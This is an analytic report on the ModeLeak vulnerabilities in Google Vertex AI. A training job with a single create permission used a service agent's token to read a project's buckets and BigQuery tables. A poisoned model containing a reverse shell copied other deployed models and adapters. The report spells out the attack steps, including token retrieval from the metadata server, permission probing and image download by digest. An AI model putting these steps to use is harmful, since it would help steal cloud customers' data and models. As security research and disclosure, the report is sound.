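# Privilege escalation and model theft through Google Vertex AI custom jobs and deployed models

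## How Vertex AI runs customer code and which identity it gives that code

ModeLeak is a pair of attacks on Vertex AI, Google's managed platform for training and running machine learning models. Ofir Balassiano and Ofir Shaty of the research group Unit 42 published both in November 2024 (The Hacker News, 2024). In one attack, a user with permission to create training jobs gained access to all the data services in a customer's project. In the other, a malicious model that a customer deployed could copy the customer's other deployed models, including fine-tuned language models. Google has since fixed both flaws.

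Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells cloud security products, and its report, *ModeLeak*, advertises one of them. This commercial interest could bias the report's claims about how serious the danger is. It matters less for the attack steps, which the researchers carried out in their own test environment and documented with screenshots.

Both attacks began with researchers running their own code on Vertex AI, which is a normal use of the service. What the code could reach depended on the identity that Vertex AI attached to it. In both cases, Google rather than the customer managed that identity.

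Google introduced Vertex AI in May 2021 and renamed it Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform on April 22, 2026 (Gerstenhaber and Bachman, 2026). Vertex AI Pipelines, for example, became Agent Platform Pipelines (Google Cloud, *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, 2026), and what Unit 42 called a custom job is now a serverless training job (Google Cloud, *Create a serverless training job*). But the programming interface still has a resource named CustomJob, and the permissions still begin with "aiplatform". The attacks predate the renaming, so the name Vertex AI fits Unit 42's account.

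### Projects, permissions and roles

A Google Cloud project is a container for what a customer creates, such as files, databases, virtual machines and trained models. A company can have many projects and group them in folders under one organization. Every action on something inside a project requires a permission, which Identity and Access Management (IAM) checks for.

Google Cloud names each permission by its service, resource and verb. For example, the permission to create a custom job in Vertex AI is aiplatform.customJobs.create. Administrators can grant permissions only in bundles called roles. They grant a role through a role binding, a record that links the role to a principal. A principal is IAM's term for any identity that can act, whether a person or software. When a principal attempts an action, IAM checks for a binding that gives it a role with the required permission, and blocks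 the attempt if there is none.

Where the administrator places the binding matters as much as which role it contains. A role that lets its holder read files applies to a single storage bucket if it is bound there, but to every bucket in the project if it is bound on the project. This includes buckets created later, because resources inherit the bindings of whatever contains them. Inheritance saves a great deal of administrative work, but it also means that a single overly broad binding can expose a whole project.

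Google recommends that customers create narrower custom roles because its predefined roles often include more permissions than a person needs. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* lists the permission to create custom jobs in the predefined Vertex AI administrator role, along with hundreds of other permissions, and also in the editor role.

### Accounts for software

A backup program that runs at night has to read files while nobody is logged in, so it needs an identity of its own. Google Cloud provides service accounts for this. Like any other principal, a service account holds roles through role bindings, and a program that runs under it can do what those roles permit.

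A customer can create service accounts and set each one's permissions. To attach a service account to a machine or job, a user needs the iam.serviceAccounts.actAs permission (usually shortened to actAs) on that account. Without this check, anyone who can start a machine could attach the most powerful service account in the project to it.

Google also creates service accounts, called service agents, for its own services, which often need access to a customer's resources to work. The logging service, for example, can deliver logs to a customer's storage bucket only if it has an identity with permission to write there. Google usually creates a service agent when the customer first uses the service, and in many cases automatically grants it a role on the customer's project. According to Google Cloud, service agents are not located in the customer's project and do not appear in its list of service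 accounts. The console also hides their role bindings until the administrator ticks a box to include them. An administrator can therefore run a project for years without noticing which service agents have access to it.

Google describes service agents as accounts that customers "can't access" directly. It enforces this on ordinary virtual machines, where customers can attach accounts they manage themselves but not service agents. Vertex AI, however, runs a customer's training code under a service agent by default.

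### How a running program proves who it is

A program on a Google Cloud virtual machine can use the machine's service account without a password. It requests an access token for the account from the metadata server, which is reachable from inside the machine and requires no further authorization. The server also provides facts about the machine, such as its name and network settings. Requests and responses never leave the physical computer that runs the virtual machine, so an outsider cannot intercept them in transit.

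The protection is weaker against code already running on the machine. According to Google Cloud's *About VM metadata*, any process that can query the metadata server can read every value on it, so Google advises caution with third-party programs. A customer has to isolate any process that should not have access to the server. In effect, the identity belongs to the machine, so a data scientist's training script and a hostile library that came with it can both obtain equally valid tokens.

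An access token is a string of characters that a program attaches to each request it sends to a Google service. Most are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, however they got them. Google Cloud's *Token types* contrasts these with bound tokens, which also require the sender to prove that they are the rightful owner. A service account's access token expires after one hour by default, though an organization can permit lifetimes of up to twelve hours. Nobody can revoke the token before it expires, and code that is still running on the machine can fetch a new one when it does.

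A token allows an action only if both the service account's roles and the token's OAuth scopes permit it. The scopes are limits written into the token that determine which Google APIs it can be used with.

In an example from Google Cloud, a machine's service account has the storage administrator role, which includes the right to delete files, but the machine's scope is read-only access to storage. A program on that machine can therefore read files but not delete them. If the scope covers all Google Cloud services, the same program can also delete files. If the role instead permits only reading, the program can only read, however wide the scope.

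In practice, scopes often do little to limit access. Google calls the scope settings on virtual machines a legacy method, and they have no effect on calls that use gRPC, one of the protocols programs use to communicate with Google's services. For virtual machines, Google recommends setting the one scope that covers every service and controlling access through roles. This is simpler to manage, but only the roles then limit access, because *R* ∩ *S* equals *R* when *S* covers every service. Google also notes elsewhere in its documentation that narrower scopes can reduce the damage from stolen tokens.

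### Containers, registries, buckets and clusters

Vertex AI runs customer code in containers. A container is a running copy of a container image, a software package that holds a program and everything it depends on. The image can hold any program, which makes the format useful for machine learning, where every team uses its own mix of libraries.

An image registry stores images for machines to download. Google's registry, Artifact Registry, divides its contents into repositories, each with its own access rules. Docker Hub is a well-known public registry.

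Files such as training data and model weights are stored in buckets, which are named containers in Google's Cloud Storage service. Tables of business data are more often stored in BigQuery, Google's database for large-scale analysis.

Kubernetes runs containers across a group of machines called a cluster. It places the containers on machines in small units called pods and restarts them when they fail. A cluster has its own accounts and permissions, separate from IAM. Google Cloud can link the two systems so that a Google Cloud service account also has certain rights inside a cluster.

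### The path of a model through Vertex AI

Vertex AI uses three kinds of project. The customer project, which Unit 42 also calls the source project, holds the customer's data and model registry. The customer's jobs and models run in a tenant project, which Google manages and dedicates to a single customer project or deployment. Google operates the service from its own producer projects, where it also keeps its internal container images.

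Palo Alto Networks traces a model through these projects in a four-step diagram. A customer wants to tune this model, which means training it further on the customer's own data.

A data scientist first defines the work in the customer project through Vertex AI Pipelines, which automates training workflows. IAM checks this request against that person's own roles. None of the data scientist's training code has run at this point. According to Unit 42, the tuning that follows runs on Google's machines, in a tenant project dedicated to the customer project. Balassiano and Shaty do not name the identity that Google's side of the pipeline runs under.

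The training code runs as a custom job on Google's machines, in a different tenant project that the customer does not administer. The user can supply either a Python program, which Vertex AI runs inside a container prepared by Google, or a container image stored in Artifact Registry or Docker Hub. Vertex AI then starts a copy of the container on each worker machine that the job calls for. It runs the code whether the user wrote it or found it elsewhere.

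The customer's code must read the training set from a bucket or a BigQuery table in the customer project and write its results back. Running on a machine in somebody else's project gives it no right to do so, so its access depends on the identity it runs as. According to Google Cloud, the training container runs by default as the customer project's Custom Code Service Agent, which exists for this purpose. The same default applies to hyperparameter tuning jobs, which train a model repeatedly with different settings, and to custom training pipelines. Every customer project has its own Custom Code Service Agent, which has the project number in its address and is distinct from the main Vertex AI service agent.

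Code in a custom job runs with the permissions of the Custom Code Service Agent, unless the user attaches a custom service account. When Unit 42 tested it, this agent had wide access by default to storage and BigQuery in the customer project. The job may therefore be able to read a bucket that the data scientist who requested it cannot. Although the container runs outside the customer project, its identity has role bindings that grant access to resources inside that project.

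When the job finishes, a new tuned model appears in the model registry, back in the customer project. No customer code runs at this step. The registry holds models the customer trained on Vertex AI and models imported from elsewhere, and both have the same option to deploy.

A model in the registry can include a reference to a program as well as the model's weights. When Balassiano and Shaty exported an ordinary trained model, they found files with the weights and a configuration file that named a container image, which is the program that loads the weights and answers requests. Anyone who imports a model may therefore be importing a program too. Google supports this as a normal use of the service. Google Cloud's *Use a custom container for inference* covers images that customers build themselves and mentions existing ones from a third party "that you trust", which leaves customers to decide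 whom to trust.

In the last step, a user with the necessary permission deploys the model to an endpoint, the address at which it will answer requests. Vertex AI then starts a container from the image specified for the model. The container again runs on Google's machines, in a third tenant project, and in Unit 42's test it ran on a Kubernetes cluster in that project. It runs whatever code the image contains, which might be a standard server from Google, a program that the customer wrote or, with an imported model, a stranger's code.

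By default, a deployed model runs under a different identity from a training job. Google Cloud describes this identity as a service account that the platform manages and that is separate from the service agents. This report calls it the prediction service account; in Unit 42's test environment it was named "custom-online-prediction". Google documents that the account can read the model files that Vertex AI makes available to the container, and tells customers not to rely on it for anything else. Customers cannot change its permissions, but they can replace it by attaching their own service account when they deploy the model.

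Balassiano and Shaty found that Vertex AI also puts the container image for each new deployment into a dedicated repository inside the tenant project, and that storage buckets there held the deployed models' files. There are therefore at least two copies of a deployed model, and the customer's role bindings control who can read only the one in the customer project. Google sets the role bindings for the copy in the tenant project.

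## How a custom training job gained access to the project's data

The first attack required one permission in the customer project, `aiplatform.customJobs.create`. With it, the researchers obtained an identity that could read every storage bucket and BigQuery table in the project. Palo Alto Networks calls this a "classic privilege escalation", in which someone with few rights gains those of a more powerful identity.

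### The starting permission

Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform IAM permissions* lists the permissions required for each operation on the platform. For creating a custom job, it lists only aiplatform.customJobs.create. Looking up a job, listing a project's jobs and cancelling a job each require a different permission, so an account with only the create permission cannot check whether its own job has finished. An attacker can get around this by writing code that reports back by itself.

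The permission gives no direct access to data. Opening a bucket or querying a table requires separate storage or BigQuery permissions, so an administrator might reasonably give this one to a new analyst, a contractor or a program that retrains a model every night. The attacker could be one of those people, or an outsider who had stolen one of those accounts. Unit 42 calls its starting identity its "original service account", which suggests that the researchers began from a software account rather than a person's login. Google describes the create permission as "highly privileged" in its 2026 role list, but an administrator could not tell that from the permission's name.

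In Google's web console, users can create a custom job only through a training pipeline, and creating a pipeline requires a separate permission. Someone with only the custom job permission would have to use Google's command-line tool or API, as many data scientists already do.

### The submitted job

Users who supply their own container image for a job can also replace the command the container runs at startup, according to Google Cloud's *Configure container settings for Vertex AI serverless training*.

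Unit 42 identified two ways to make a job run hostile code. An attacker could put commands in the job's configuration or build an image that opens a reverse shell, a program that connects from the target machine to a computer the attacker controls and runs the commands it receives. The researchers built an image, which gave them a live session inside the container. This was useful because they did not yet know what they would find there. An attacker who already knew which data to take could have the job copy it without a live session.

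One permission was enough partly because a custom job can use an image from Docker Hub. An attacker who could not upload to the customer's own registry could publish an image on Docker Hub and name it in the job. The attacker could also replace the image's start command, which weakens any defence that relies on inspecting images, because a harmless image can be made to run commands its author did not intend.

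Vertex AI ran the researchers' image in a tenant project, as it would for any other job. According to Google Cloud's *Custom containers overview*, the service cleans up the machines once a job succeeds or hits an unrecoverable error.

### The identity and its token

From inside the container, the researchers found that their code was running as the Custom Code Service Agent of the customer project they had started from. They had not needed to request this default identity or hold the actAs permission. Users need that permission when they name an account for the job, according to a copy of Google's interface definition on the code site Rust Digger.

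The researchers then queried the metadata server and acquired the Custom Code Service Agent's credentials. When code uses these credentials to request data from Cloud Storage or BigQuery, IAM checks whether the agent may read the data, not whether the person who submitted the job may. IAM checked that person's roles only when the job was created, and only to see whether they could create jobs.

A legitimate training script obtains a token in the same way to load its training set. The attack did not require a stolen password or an escape from the container.

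The tokens' one-hour default lifetime is a weak limit. A job that runs for ten hours can keep renewing its token, and if the token also works away from the machine, the attacker could copy the last one elsewhere and have almost eleven hours of access in total. The attacker can then submit another job, and keeps any data already copied out.

### What the token opened

Palo Alto Networks' report lists the permissions that the agent held in the customer project during the test. It highlights that the agent could list all service accounts, access all BigQuery tables, and create, delete, read and write all storage buckets. The list also includes iam.serviceAccounts.getAccessToken, which the text does not discuss.

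The researchers write that they could list, read and export data from buckets and BigQuery datasets (named groups of tables) that should have been closed to them. This is the best-supported part of the finding. In a machine learning project, the buckets are likely to hold training data and saved models, and the tables may hold the business records behind that data. But the agent's access wasn't limited to buckets used for machine learning, so if a company kept its payroll files in the same project, a training job could read those too.

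Besides stealing data, an attacker could use write and delete access to alter training examples before the next training run, replace a saved model, or erase the only copy of a dataset. Tampering with training data could be harder to notice than deletion, because the next model would still train and might still perform well on most inputs. These possibilities are inferred from the permissions, as Unit 42 does not report changing or deleting anything. The right to create buckets is less dangerous by itself, though an attacker could use a new bucket to collect files before copying them out.

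An attacker who lists a project's service accounts learns which software identities exist and which might be worth taking over, but doesn't gain access to what those identities can reach.

The getAccessToken permission could make such a takeover possible because it lets its holder obtain an access token for another service account and act as that account. According to Google Cloud's *Roles for service account authentication*, the holder can then access everything that the other account can. An attacker could list the project's service accounts, choose one with wider roles than the Custom Code Service Agent and request a token for it. Google warns that its default service accounts automatically receive the editor role, which covers most resources in a project, so one of these would be an obvious choice.

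This second escalation could have exposed every service account in the project if Google had granted the agent's role on the project, but only one if Google had granted it on a single service account. Unit 42 describes the permissions it lists as granted "in the source project", which suggests that the role was granted on the project.

The researchers do not say that they tried it, however, and the permission would have been enough only if the token's OAuth scopes also allowed the request. Shparaga and Hasson (2026) found in *Double Agent* that the scopes on the same agent's token blocked IAM operations. If the same limit applied in Unit 42's test, the researchers could not have used the token to list other accounts or take them over, because both are IAM operations. The limit would not have affected access to the buckets and tables.

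In a summary that The Hacker News quoted, the researchers claim access to "all data services in the project". They name only Cloud Storage and BigQuery, and the report does not describe reading from Google Cloud's other databases. "All data in the project's buckets and BigQuery tables" would describe their finding more exactly.

### An invented example with 40 buckets

In this invented example, a company has a project with 40 storage buckets and several BigQuery tables. One of its analysts can only read a single bucket, which holds sales figures, and create custom jobs. The table compares what the analyst can do directly with what the analyst's job can do if it runs under the default agent with the permissions Unit 42 observed.

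| Action | Analyst's own account | Analyst's job |
|---|---|---|
| Read files | In 1 bucket | In all 40 buckets |
| Write or delete files | In no bucket | In all 40 buckets |
| Create new buckets | No | Yes |
| Read BigQuery tables | None | All |
| List service accounts | No | Yes, if the token's scopes allow it |
| Act as other service accounts | No | Perhaps; Unit 42 does not report trying it |

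To train a model on the sales figures, the analyst's job would need to read one bucket and perhaps write its results to another. But it can also read, overwrite and empty the other 38 buckets, which are unrelated to the task.

The job doesn't change the analyst's own permissions, so an administrator who looks them up will still find read access to one bucket and the right to create jobs. To discover the wider access, the administrator would have to know that custom jobs run under the service agent and then look up that agent's roles, which the console hides by default.

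The number can also grow beyond 40. If the agent's role is granted on the whole project, the analyst's next job will also have access to a bucket that a colleague creates next month. The agent normally can't access buckets in other projects, but Google Cloud explains how to give its service agents that access for customers whose data is spread across several projects. Suppose an administrator gives the Custom Code Service Agent access to a bucket of medical records in another project so that one team can train on it. Every later job that runs under the agent, including the analyst's, can then read those records.

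A malicious library in an honest analyst's training script could obtain the same token, so careful vetting of staff would not be enough to protect the other 39 buckets. Unit 42 did not test this variant of the attack.

### Google's internal images

Besides the token, the researchers extracted the script that the virtual machine runs when it boots, which Unit 42 calls the user-data script. It gave the researchers a view of how Google creates the machines that run custom jobs, along with details of the internal repositories where Google keeps container images.

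Unit 42 used those details to download images from the repositories, which its original service account had no permission to do. The report's overview diagram shows the same escalation leading to both Google's internal registry and the customer's data, so the researchers appear to have used the service agent's credentials for both.

The two findings affect different parties, because the buckets and tables belonged to the customer and the images belonged to Google. Customers can examine their own role bindings and run their jobs under an account with fewer permissions, but they cannot control who can read the repositories in a producer project.

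Someone with a copy of Google's images could examine parts of the service for further weaknesses. Images can also contain passwords or keys that a developer forgot to remove. The researchers do not describe what was in the images they downloaded, and do not report finding secrets or other customers' data.

The researchers also write that they could not determine the extent of the problem, because Google grants permissions on each repository separately, so access to one does not imply access to another. They would have needed the name of every internal repository and would then have had to try each one. The test therefore established that at least some restricted images were readable, but only Google could find out how many more there were.

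The machine running the job may have needed part of this access itself, because it probably had to download some of Google's own software to run alongside the customer's container. This would explain why the start-up script mentioned the repositories. It would not explain why code supplied by a customer could use the same access, since a training program has no need for Google's internal images.

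### Why running the code was not the flaw

Unit 42 calls the attack "custom code injection", which could mislead readers. In a typical injection attack, a program expects data, such as a name typed into a web form, but mistakenly runs the attacker's text as a command. Vertex AI custom jobs are designed to run code that users supply, so running the attacker's code was not itself a flaw.

Google Cloud describes custom jobs as the basic way to run custom training code on Vertex AI. It also offers custom containers so that customers can use software the platform does not otherwise support, including software unrelated to machine learning. Google cannot list every legitimate program in advance, because new training methods often require new code. It also cannot easily recognize a malicious program by its behaviour, because legitimate training jobs also request a token, read large amounts of data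 and write files.

If the analyst in the 40-bucket example submits the same hostile image but the job runs under a different identity, a custom service account that can read only the sales bucket, the reverse shell still opens and the metadata server still returns a token. But the token gives access only to that bucket, which the analyst could already read, so the analyst gains no data.

Now suppose the company keeps the default agent but forbids custom images. The analyst can still supply a Python program to run in one of Google's prebuilt containers. That program can also query the metadata server, and the token it receives gives access to all 40 buckets. Restricting the code therefore achieves very little compared with restricting the job's identity, which removed all access to the customer's other data.

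Google's documentation describes a safer arrangement, in which many users can launch jobs in a project but each user's jobs can access only a certain table or bucket. It lists this among the reasons to use a custom service account. This is what the analyst's employer would want, but the customer has to set it up.

A broad default has some justification, because training code has to read data and Google cannot know in advance which bucket a customer will use. If the agent started with no access, every new customer's first job would fail until someone granted the agent the right role. SC Media notes that the agent's permissions went far beyond what is needed to launch a job, but this comparison is a little unfair, because a job needs more access while it runs than its user needs to launch it. Still, reading a training set does not require permission to delete files in every bucket or to obtain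 tokens for other service accounts.

The start-up script is a partial exception to the argument that the identity was at fault. Training jobs often need a token from the metadata server, so blocking all access to the server would break many legitimate jobs. But a job has no obvious need to read the instructions Google used to set up the machine, so Google could in principle hide those instructions from customer code without making custom jobs less useful. That would have made the internal repositories harder to find, although anyone who learned their names some other way could still have used the agent's permission to read them.

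## How a poisoned model copied the other deployed models

The second attack took place at deployment, the last step of a model's path through Vertex AI. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks built a model package containing hostile code and deployed it to an endpoint in their test project. They then used the identity that Vertex AI gave the deployed package, a prediction service account with only read access, to copy the project's other deployed models.

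The poisoned model read the copies of deployed models in a tenant project, whereas the hostile training job in the first attack read the customer's own buckets and tables. A company that had limited who could read its model registry could therefore still have had models from it stolen.

### Turning an ordinary model into a poisoned one

The researchers began with a harmless model they had trained on Vertex AI. A screenshot shows an evaluation of it from December 8, 2023, and Palo Alto Networks published the findings on November 12, 2024.

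They exported this model from the registry to a storage bucket, which Google allows so that customers can run their models elsewhere. Google Cloud's *Export AutoML tabular models* describes the procedure for models that Google's AutoML tool has trained on tables of data. The customer downloads the model files and the container image named in the model's configuration file, then starts the image with the files attached.

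The researchers altered the image to open a reverse shell, the same kind of outgoing connection they had used in the training job. They then imported the modified model into the registry and deployed it. When Vertex AI started the container, the reverse shell connected back to them.

The attack did not require changing the model's weights, and the researchers do not mention doing so. Someone who examined only the weights of such a model would find nothing wrong. Checking only the image would not be enough either, because Hadad (2026), in *Pickle in the Middle*, hid hostile code in the model file and left Google's standard image in place.

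Vertex AI requires little of the program inside an image. According to Google Cloud's *Custom container requirements for inference*, it must be a web server that accepts connections, answers health checks and responds to prediction requests. The customer can write it in any programming language. If Vertex AI cannot connect to a new container after four attempts, it restarts the container. These checks test whether the server works, so a poisoned image that also served ordinary predictions would pass them and give its users little reason for suspicion. Unit 42 does not say whether its altered image still produced predictions.

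The server also must run as long as the model is deployed, whereas a training job eventually ends. So an attacker inside a deployed model could have weeks to look around, getting a new access token whenever the old one expired.

### How the model could reach a victim

In Unit 42's scenario, an attacker uploads a poisoned model to a public repository. A data scientist at another company, unaware of the hostile code, downloads the model, imports it into Vertex AI and deploys it. The attacker needs no account or permission in the victim's project, because the data scientist has the right permissions and carries out every step that IAM checks.

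The researchers tested only the second half of this scenario. They made, imported and deployed the poisoned model themselves, so the test does not show how easily someone else would be fooled into deploying it.

The attack also faces a practical obstacle that the researchers do not discuss. Google Cloud currently requires the image for a deployed model to be in Artifact Registry, in the region where the customer creates the model, and in a repository that the customer's main Vertex AI service agent can read, whereas custom jobs can use images from Docker Hub. The data scientist would therefore have to copy the attacker's image into the company's own registry or point Vertex AI to a repository that the attacker had opened to outsiders. People do follow installation instructions like these, but either step takes more work than downloading a file of weights.

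A later test, described in *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), came closer to the full scenario. It used Hugging Face, a public site where developers share models under names that combine the author's name with the model's. Customers can deploy many Hugging Face models directly from Model Garden, Vertex AI's model catalogue. When an author deletes their Hugging Face account, anyone can register the same author name again.

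Saraf and Balassiano found several models in the catalogue that Google still marked as verified for deployment even though their authors had deleted their accounts. They registered one of the abandoned account names and uploaded their own model, containing a reverse shell, under the old model's name. A victim would only have had to choose the model from Google's list to deploy it. Once Vertex AI had deployed it, Saraf and Balassiano had a session in the endpoint's container.

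This is good evidence that a poisoned model could arrive through a public repository, but it is not evidence that attackers could still steal other models in 2025, because Saraf and Balassiano describe the container as having "a limited scope" and do not report copying anything from it. They reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared and prevents customers from deploying them.

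The attacker could also be an insider. Under the conditions of Unit 42's test, an employee who can import and deploy models but isn't allowed to read other teams' models could deliberately deploy a poisoned model and copy theirs. This would be a privilege escalation much like the one through custom jobs, but it would start from the permission to deploy a model.

### From one account to three clusters

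Once the reverse shell opened, the researchers found that they were running as the prediction service account. They needed to find out what the account could do, but it didn't have permission to read the tenant project's IAM policy, which records who holds which roles.

The researchers could use another Google Cloud function, which takes a list of permissions and returns the ones the caller holds. With enough guesses, this reveals nearly as much about the caller's own access as the policy would. The researchers used it to work out the account's permissions in the tenant project, all of which they describe as read-only.

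The researchers next listed the project's resources and found three Kubernetes clusters. The poisoned model was running on a newly created one. The contents of another were 85 days old, so that cluster had existed long before they deployed this model.

Clusters have their own permissions, so an account that can see a cluster can't necessarily look inside it. But the prediction service account could also obtain credentials for the clusters. The researchers attribute this to IAM Workload Identity Federation, Google's name for the link between cloud and cluster accounts. Because the account already had this access, they did not have to steal a password or exploit a bug in Kubernetes.

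With the credentials, the researchers could list the pods in the cluster, the containers in each pod and the images those containers came from. They also found that the prediction service account was linked to several Kubernetes accounts, so they inferred that the account would work in the other clusters too. They later confirmed this by listing what ran there.

The researchers then tried to create, update and delete resources in the cluster, attach to running containers and execute commands inside them, but every attempt failed. If the last two had worked, an attacker might have entered another model's container and watched its users' requests. The table lists what the account could and could not do in the test.

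| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| Read the tenant project's IAM policy | Refused |
| Find out which permissions the account held | Worked |
| List the clusters and obtain credentials for them | Worked |
| List pods, containers and images | Worked |
| Create, delete or update resources in the cluster | Refused |
| Attach to containers or execute commands in them | Refused |
| Copy container images from the tenant project | Worked |
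| List and copy the tenant project's storage buckets | Worked |

Limiting access to read-only makes sense for preventing damage, but it does little to prevent theft, because a copy of a model's weights works as well as the original.

In the test, the account could do much more than read its own model's files, the only permission that Google Cloud documents. Google advises customers not to rely on the account having any other permissions, but this does not mean that it has none.

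Some of the extra access may have been for pulling container images. Google Cloud says that Vertex AI pulls them with "the default service account", even when the customer has attached a custom service account to the model. If this means the prediction service account, it would explain why the account could read image repositories, but not why it could read those of other deployments. That depends on how Google designed the account.

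### Copying the container images

The researchers looked first at the new cluster, where their model was running. Their report shows two pods running versions of the poisoned image from two separate deployments, both of them the researchers' own. The images were in separate repositories in the tenant project, and the prediction service account could view both.

The container had no access to Docker, the usual tool for downloading images, and the account could not start a new container that did. The image's ordinary version label did not work in the download request either, so the researchers looked up the image's digest, a fingerprint that identifies one exact version. A read-only account could also look up the digest. The researchers then downloaded the images from outside the container, using the account's access token with a different tool, and saved them as archive files that they could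 move anywhere.

The researchers then used the same method on the other two clusters. They found one image named "prediction-server" in the 85-day-old cluster and two more in the other. These three images belonged to models that other teams had deployed in the researchers' project. The researchers could download all three, which they describe as surprising.

The three copied images were probably Google's standard serving software, from which a thief would learn little about the models. They belonged to three different deployed models but had the same name, "prediction-server", and the same version label, which looks like a date and time in November 2023. TECH PLAY's *機械学習初心者がVertex AI AutoMLで年収予測してみた(後編)*, a Japanese tutorial on predicting people's incomes with AutoML, uses a public Google image with the same name and a label in the same form. Unit 42 writes that its researchers had the images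 first and gained the models only when they reached the storage buckets, which also fits this explanation.

Other customers could have lost more at this stage, because Google Cloud lets them put a model's weights inside its container image instead of in separate files. Anyone who copied such an image would have the whole model, along with any code the company had written to prepare its inputs or adjust its answers.

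### Copying the model files and adapters

If a customer keeps the model weights outside the container image, the container has to load them when it starts. According to Google Cloud, Vertex AI gives the container the address of a copy of the weights in a managed bucket. The prediction service account must therefore be able to read that bucket.

In Unit 42's test, the account could list all the buckets in the tenant project and copy their contents. The researchers found that Vertex AI had uploaded the files of every deployed model there, in directories that resembled those of the model they had exported at the start.

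A thief would then have both the model files and the server image, the same two parts that a customer receives through a normal export. Google explains how to run these parts outside Google Cloud for AutoML models trained on tables. The researchers do not report running any of the stolen copies, but they had what they needed to do so for models of this kind. Using the same type of account in a later test, Hadad read another deployment's files and found a complete model with its trained weights, which supports the view that such buckets hold usable models.

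The buckets did not have readable names, so the researchers had to work out which model each one belonged to. The paths inside them contained deployed model IDs, which are long numbers that Vertex AI assigns when a customer deploys a model to an endpoint. This ID differs from the model's ID in the registry.

The researchers took a deployed model ID from a bucket path and searched the customer project's endpoints for it. The matching endpoint's record also contained the ordinary model ID, which they found in the customer's model registry. This let them match a directory of files in Google's tenant project to a named model in the registry.

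An outside attacker might not have been able to complete this last part. The endpoint records and the registry belong to the customer project, which the researchers controlled, and the researchers do not say which identity they used for the search. Someone with only the poisoned model's access would still have the files, but the models might have been identified only by number, and the attacker might have had to guess their purpose from the files.

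Google's console let the researchers export ordinary machine learning models but disabled the export button for fine-tuned language models. They still found adapter files for tuned language models in the buckets they had copied. One file's name ended in ".txt", although it contained weights rather than readable text.

The disabled button blocked only the normal way to export a model, so an account that could read the storage directly could still copy the files. However, an adapter contains only the weights that fine-tuning adds to a base model, so a thief would still need the base model to have a working language model. Unit 42's statement that it could export "both ML and LLM models" is therefore too broad. The language model files its report describes are adapters, and it does not describe copying a base model.

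### Whose models the researchers copied

The researchers copied models only from their own test project. They say so directly, and the identifiers they traced led back to their own model registry. Some of the models belonged to "other teams", but these were teams that had deployed models in the same project, not other Google customers.

The researchers do not describe trying to enter another customer's tenant project, so their test does not show whether the prediction service account could have done so.

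Unit 42 warns in its introduction to the attack that a poisoned model can take "every other ML and LLM model in the project", but later claims only the models that someone had deployed to an endpoint. The narrower claim fits the evidence better, since the researchers were reading copies that Vertex AI had made for serving. They show how they matched some of the identifiers but do not publish a full list of buckets and models, so readers cannot check whether they had all the deployed ones.

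Unit 42 reports finding only deployed models, and it is unclear whether undeployed models were also at risk. Google Cloud says that Vertex AI copies a model into its managed directory when a customer creates the model in the registry, before deployment. If those copies are kept in the same tenant project as the deployed models, the prediction service account might have been able to read them too.

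Suppose a company has two customer projects. The first has twelve models in its registry, five of them deployed, and the second has three deployed models. A data scientist deploys a poisoned model in the first project. Under the conditions of the test, the attacker could copy the five deployed models, and might or might not be able to copy the seven undeployed ones. The test gives no reason to think the attacker could copy the three models in the second project, and no other company's models would be affected.

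All five stolen models would keep working as before, which makes the theft harder for their owners to notice than sabotage would be. The malicious code did not spread to the other models, so Unit 42's name for the attack, a "model-to-model infection" scenario, is a poor description.

### Errors in press accounts

Unit 42's researchers did not replace any model. The prediction service account had read-only permissions, and their attempts to create, update and delete resources in the cluster all failed. Some news reports described a more serious attack. Techzine's *Vertex AI vulnerabilities left Google customers exposed* states that the flaws let attackers access customers' language models and replace them with malicious variants. Techzine may have mistaken the poisoned model, which a victim deploys alongside the others, for a replacement.

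An attacker who had used a training job instead might have been able to overwrite a saved model, because training jobs used a different account, the Custom Code Service Agent, which could write to the customer's buckets.

The headline of the Techzine article is partly fair, because before Google's fixes, a customer who deployed a poisoned model could have lost the other deployed models in the same project. But "exposed" can also suggest that outsiders could reach any customer's models at will, or had already done so. The headline of Abdullahi (2024), *Google Vertex AI Vulnerability Exposes Customer Data*, also suggests an actual leak, while the article itself says that the flaws "may have exposed" models and limits the theft to models within a project. Neither article identifies a customer who lost anything, and Unit 42 describes no use of the attack outside its own test.

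The researchers could send any command through kubectl, the standard tool for controlling a Kubernetes cluster, but the cluster rejected those that would have changed something. The Hacker News gives a mostly accurate account but overstates this access by saying that the attacker could run "arbitrary kubectl commands", which would include commands to start, change or delete anything running on the cluster.

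SC Media was more careful. It reported that the researchers worked in a test environment and that the poisoned model gave them read-only access. It made one mistake, saying that they extracted images of all the models "stored in the environment", when Unit 42 claims this only for deployed models.

Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* describes a vulnerability in Vertex AI Experiments, published in February 2026, that allowed an attacker without a login to run code in another customer's environment ("cross-tenant remote code execution"). In Unit 42's 2024 test, by contrast, the hostile code ran only because someone in the project had deployed it, and the models it copied came from that same project.

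## What a stolen adapter is worth

Palo Alto Networks warns that attackers with a customer's adapter files "could replicate your custom tuning" and learn sensitive information from them. Their ability to do either depends largely on also having the base model, which the files do not include.

### How an adapter changes a model

A language model consists mostly of matrices, which are large tables of numbers called weights. As text passes through the model, each matrix *W* turns one list of numbers, *x*, into another, *Wx*. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, which takes a lot of memory and produces a second full-sized model to store.

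Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the common way to avoid this. The method, introduced in *LoRA* (2021), freezes *W* and trains two much smaller matrices, *B* and *A*. In place of *W*, the tuned model uses

*W* + (α/*r*)*BA*

Whoever tunes the model chooses the rank *r*, which is a small number. *B* has as many rows as *W* but only *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and as many columns as *W*. Their product therefore has the same shape as *W* and can be added to it. The constant α scales the adapter's contribution. *B* usually starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged base model.

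If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, *B* and *A* contain 65,536 weights each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.8% of the number in *W*. The table gives the same calculation for other ranks.

| Rank | Weights in *B* and *A* | Compared with *W* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,192 | 0.05% |
| 4 | 32,768 | 0.2% |
| 16 | 131,072 | 0.8% |
| 64 | 524,288 | 3.1% |
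| 1,024 | 8,388,608 | 50% |

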